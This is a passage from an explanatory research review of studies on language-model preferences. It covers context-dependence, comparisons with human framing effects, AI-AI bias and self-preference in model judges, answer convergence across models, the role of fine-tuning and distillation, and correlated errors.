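| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the top row was 48.7% to 53.6%, so preferred outcomes had little or no average effect on quality. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse entries and that the judges could tell the difference.

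This is fairly strong evidence against a simple link between choosing an outcome and working for it, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. Even the lower-ranked outcomes usually saved lives, and a person might prefer one charity to another but write an equally good essay for either. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although the harmful outcomes did lower the quality of their work.

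The two studies are compatible because *AI Revealed Preferences* measured which task a model chose, while the incentive study measured how well it did a task that someone else had chosen. The incentive study cites a similar result from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

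### People's preferences shift too

People who think models have stable profiles can reply that human preferences change with wording too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain instead of taking a gamble. When they described the same results as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option.

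The answer format matters for people too. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but asked a higher price to sell the second bet. *AI Revealed Preferences* notes that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose when the choice is real.

Context-dependence doesn't by itself show that a model has no preference profile. If it did, people wouldn't have one either, because their preferences also vary with context. But this comparison with people doesn't show that models do have a profile. It also doesn't show whether models are as stable as people, because none of the main experiments here tested people with the same changes of wording or setting.

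A fairer test would give people and models the same questions in several wordings and repeat each wording. For two wordings of a choice between K options, we could then calculate

share of the preference that survives = (agreement between wordings − 1/K) / (average agreement within a wording − 1/K)

Suppose a person and a model each choose between two cards. The person gives the same answer 80% of the time when the wording stays the same and 74% when it changes. For the model, the figures are 98% and 74%. Random answers would match 50% of the time. Of the agreement above that level, 80% remains for the person when the wording changes, compared with only 50% for the model. The model looks less stable on this measure, even though both are equally consistent across wordings, because its answers to identical prompts are more consistent.

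### Large differences survive better than small ones

The random utility model helps explain why a ranking can look stable overall while many individual choices change. Suppose each setting adds a different random amount to each option's score, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two options whose scores are normally 0.2 apart will switch order in about a third of settings, while two that are 3 apart will almost never switch.

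Several results fit this pattern. In Lee's study, all eight models ranked security and concern for everyone's welfare among their top three values overall, and ranked either pleasure or power last. Choices between security and welfare were among the most likely to change from story to story. In the study of writing tasks, models ranked major world events more consistently than outcomes involving human lives.

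The overall correlation of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds because the list included outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which almost any sensible ranking would put in the same order. Among the outcomes involving human lives, the average correlation between settings was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for each model's least similar pair of settings. These closer comparisons reveal more about how models' preferences differ, but a change of setting is also most likely to reverse them.

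## Why do different models make the same choices?

Models from rival companies often agreed in the earlier studies, whether they were picking important sentences, ranking states of the world or comparing baby names. There are at least six possible reasons, and each predicts something different:

| Possible reason | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Some options are better, and capable models notice | Careful human judges make the same choices |
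| Models share surface habits, such as favoring long or polished text | Agreement falls when the options match on those features |
| Models learned from much of the same text | Models already agree before companies train them to be assistants |
| Companies train their assistants in similar ways | Agreement appears during that later training |
| Some models learned from other models' outputs | Models agree most with the models they learned from |
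| Every model received the same instruction | People and weaker models agree just as much when they get that instruction |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If models favor polished text, for example, they may have learned this from the same web pages, from each other's output, or both.

### Do models prefer text that models wrote?

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that language models prefer descriptions by other language models to descriptions by people, a preference they called AI-AI bias. For each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, they had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same models then chose between the person's description and a model's, seeing every pair in both orders.

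All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of comparisons, but people did so in 36%. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for models and 29% for people. If GPT-4's descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too, unless the models noticed something useful that the people missed.

This result could mean that the models like the same texts, or that each one especially likes its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separated these possibilities because the five models that made the choices had also written the model texts. In the invented example below, which has three models, each number is how often the chooser picked that model's text over a person's.

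| | Model A chooses | Model B chooses | Model C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 91% | 80% | 75% |
| Text by B | 75% | 76% | 65% |
| Text by C | 65% | 60% | 61% |

Model A picks its own text 91% of the time, which looks like favoritism, but the other two models also pick A's text more than any other. To account for this, Żatuchin treats each number as a sum:

share = baseline + appeal of the text + chooser's general liking for model-written text + own-model premium

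The premium applies only when a model judges its own text, so in a full grid it equals the average of the diagonal cells, where writer and chooser are the same, minus the average of the other cells. Here that is 76% − 70% = 6 percentage points. All three models favor their own text by 6 points, although B and C still pick A's text most often.

In the real data, the premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, and 1.9 overall. To test whether the overall figure could be chance, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the five choosers with the five writers. The premium was at least as large in 17 of them, so p is about 0.14. The 95% interval for the overall premium runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one below 3.

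Treating all 21,828 choices as independent would have made the premium look highly significant. This would have been another case of pseudoreplication, because the shares in the grid varied about four times as much as they would have if the choices were independent. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, though anyone can recalculate the results from the public data. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

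An older four-model grid by Tan and colleagues (2024) shows a larger premium, about 15 points. But each model was choosing between passages while answering a question, and a passage it had written would usually support the answer the model would have given anyway.

Even if a small premium exists, the shared preference is much bigger. It may partly be a liking for familiar text. Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they could predict more easily, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar text would find the same sentences easy to predict.

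### Do models like the same songs and music videos?

In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge K-pop by comparing two songs or two music videos by the same group. They used 373 songs and 278 videos by 14 girl groups. The models that judged songs heard only the audio, and those that judged videos saw only the pictures. The researchers ran each pair five times in each order and turned the results into rankings.

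They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. But W also depends on the number of rankings. Unrelated rankings have an average W of about 0.17 if there are six of them, and only 0.04 if there are 28. If m is the number of rankings, we can remove this effect by converting W to the average correlation between two models:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

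| | Songs | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of models | 6, from 2 families | 28, from 5 families |
| W across the 14 groups | 0.137 to 0.427 | 0.470 to 0.769 |
| Average correlation between two models | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The correlation averaged about 0.16 for songs and 0.57 for videos across the 14 groups. The average correlation between an audio model's ranking and a video model's ranking of the same songs was only 0.06.

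The instructions for songs and videos were very similar. Both told the model to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan, and listed what to judge. Models given the same instruction therefore don't always agree strongly, and neither do models from the same family. The two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one of which reasons before it answers, had a correlation of −0.09. The two audio models that agreed most, with a correlation of 0.53, came from different families.

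The audio models might be worse at judging music. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each model repeated its choices, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Music videos may also differ more visibly in quality, for example in sets and camera work. For three groups, the models' combined video ranking correlated with YouTube views about a week after release at 0.36 to 0.66, but only the highest correlation was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The 28 video model versions also include several sizes and settings of the same models, which probably raises their average agreement.

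### How similar are two answers to the same question?

Models might also resemble each other when they write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per model to each question. The paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

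The researchers compared answers at scale using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, while unrelated ones score close to 0. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs might be responsible, but they didn't test either explanation.

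Two answers to the same question share a topic and often a style, which can make them score as similar even if their ideas are different. This could explain part of the gap between a similarity of 0.8 and the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 of the original models. It selected pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and the other to a thief.

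These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether the researchers separated ideas with a language model's labels or by grouping the embeddings. The lowest average similarity between two models in the original study, 0.71, is therefore about what we would expect if the two had given different ideas.

Some convergence remains. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other. Counting metaphors gives clearer evidence of agreement between models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But answers about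 time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

The disagreement is mostly about the null, the result we would expect if the effect under study didn't exist. Each possible null answers a different question:

| Null | Typical similarity | What a clearly higher score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different questions | 0.11 | The models respond to the question |
| Different ideas in answer to the same question | 0.70 to 0.72 | The models share more than a topic and style |
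| People's answers to the same question | Unknown | The models are more alike than people are |

Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison between different questions as only a reference for the scale. Testing whether models narrow the range of human ideas requires a comparison with people's answers, the null in the bottom row, and neither study has one. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so models that do the same may just be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

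Tests that use slates also need a null hypothesis, and the weakest is that models pick at random. A stricter test subtracts the effects of position and length, as in the highlighting study, and an even stricter one compares models with people on the same slates.

### Is the most common answer just the most common word?

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoids the need for embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked just to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

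In 18 of 20 categories for which earlier researchers had recorded people's answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Differences in quality probably don't explain this, since an oak isn't a better answer than a maple.

Parikh also tested the simplest version of the shared-text explanation, that models repeat whichever word they have seen most often. The models' most popular answer was also the most widely used word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to how widely each word is used, the most popular one would have made up about 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%. "Potato" is more widely used than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the answers about vegetables and "potato" less than 1%.

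Models could still have learned from the same text in a way that counting single words would not detect. For instance, books and websites might use oaks as their standard example of a tree.

### When in training does the agreement appear?

Companies usually build an assistant in stages. They first train a base model to predict huge amounts of text. They then train it on example requests with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and finally reward the answers that score best.

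Fine-tuning on examples seems to matter most. Parikh tested three series of models with released versions from different training stages, and found that this fine-tuning moved them furthest toward the other models' answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that four models' own answers were already very similar after this stage and changed little afterward. But they measured similarity with the same kind of embedding score as Jiang and colleagues, and even different ideas can score around 0.7.

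Their next experiment is more convincing because they counted the ideas directly. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples, plus 30 that showed it how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five test topics or used the comparisons the model later favored for them. Even so, the model strongly favored a particular comparison for four of the five topics. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had revealed a preference the base model already had.

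They then added one finished metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favored, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the model's sixth most frequent comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model didn't adopt comparisons with food at all. After an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

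Fortier and colleagues say that fine-tuning can amplify a favorite but can't introduce one. Their results don't fully support this, since the model learned an odd comparison for time after training on five to seven copies of it. A company's training data could easily repeat some phrases that often. The experiment also covers only one small model and five topics.

How we interpret agreement between models depends on whether fine-tuning amplified a preference or introduced it. Suppose two base models each pick the geese 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other nine cards. They match on 20% of runs. After fine-tuning, both pick the geese 90% of the time and match on 81% of runs. The two models had the same choice probabilities as each other both before and after fine-tuning, so a version of Spearman's correction would give 1 both times. A researcher who compared only the match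 rates might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had given the models a shared taste.

Parikh similarly found that most of the models with the most unusual answers moved closer to the rest when they always gave their top-scoring answer. They differed from other models more in how much their answers varied than in which answer they favored. These unusual models had often received little fine-tuning or had learned to play a character.

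### Can models pick up preferences from each other?

Developers sometimes train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tests whether preferences can spread this way. The researchers trained teacher models on questions of opinion, then trained three student models only on the teachers' answers to other tasks, such as a multiple-choice knowledge test. On average, the students still shifted toward the teachers' values.

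So one model can pass preferences to another without anyone intending it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement between today's leading assistants arose this way, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

Distillation also complicates the evidence from base models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, when the web already contained a lot of text from ChatGPT. If the base version prefers to compare time to a river, it could have learned that from people, other models or both.

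### Are shared mistakes the same thing as shared taste?

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors on multiple-choice tests, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models made more similar errors, measured by how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer also had more errors in common.

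A newer measure, from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), allows for randomness by having each model answer every question five times. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer B four times and the right answer once, while another gives B three times, the wrong answer C once and the right answer once. There are 25 ways to pair their runs, and both models answer B in 4 × 3 = 12 of them. The measure leaves out the one pair in which both are right, so the score is 12/24, or 50%. The researchers then compare the score for each pair of models with a baseline from the other models, because some questions have a wrong answer that almost every model tends to give.

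Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people in earlier research. Caution could explain part of this. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they know nothing about the subject. The comparison with people is also rough because the human figures come from different questions.

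Two models that pick the same joke card may share a quirk, or may both have noticed that it is funnier. Shared mistakes are easier to interpret than shared tastes, because correctness can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. Quality may still explain some of the agreement, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

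Shared errors can do more harm than shared preferences. A shared error can lead a whole panel of models to approve the same bad medical advice, while a shared taste in names only means that people hear fewer different suggestions. One kind of agreement also doesn't prove the other, since two models could prefer the same jokes and still fail on different chemistry questions.

### Which experiments would separate the explanations?

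None of the simplest explanations accounts for all the agreement. Quality doesn't explain why models answer "oak", and word frequency doesn't explain why they answer "carrot". Position and length don't explain the overlap that remained in the highlighting study after the researchers subtracted their effects. The shared instruction doesn't explain that overlap either, because the small models received the same instruction as the frontier models but agreed with each other much less.

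Shared training text, similar fine-tuning and learning from other models all remain plausible, and so does quality for tasks such as judging music videos. Comparing existing companies' models can't easily separate them, because the models differ in so many ways at once. A better experiment would train two base models from scratch on separate collections of text, then fine-tune a copy of each on two separate sets of examples. The resulting four models would make their choices on the same slates:

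| What two models have in common | If training text is the cause | If fine-tuning is the cause | If quality is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training text | High agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |
| Only the fine-tuning examples | Low agreement | High agreement | High agreement |
| Neither | Low agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |

Text in two languages would work better than two random halves of the web, which would both contain thousands of pages that compare time to a river. Another option is to take one collection from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would also show how much models have picked up from each other's writing. If models that shared neither kind of training still agreed, researchers could give people the same slates and instruction. Agreement with people would support the quality explanation, although it could also mean that both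 collections contained the same human habits.

Researchers could start more cheaply by comparing existing base models with their fine-tuned versions. They should measure the probability a model assigns to each option instead of asking it to choose, because base models often fail to follow instructions. They should also correct for self-consistency, so that they don't mistake choosing the same option more often for a new preference. They could also have an editor rewrite the options in the same style and length. If agreement between models then fell to the level found among people, a shared habit of favoring certain styles or lengths would be the likely cause of the extra agreement.
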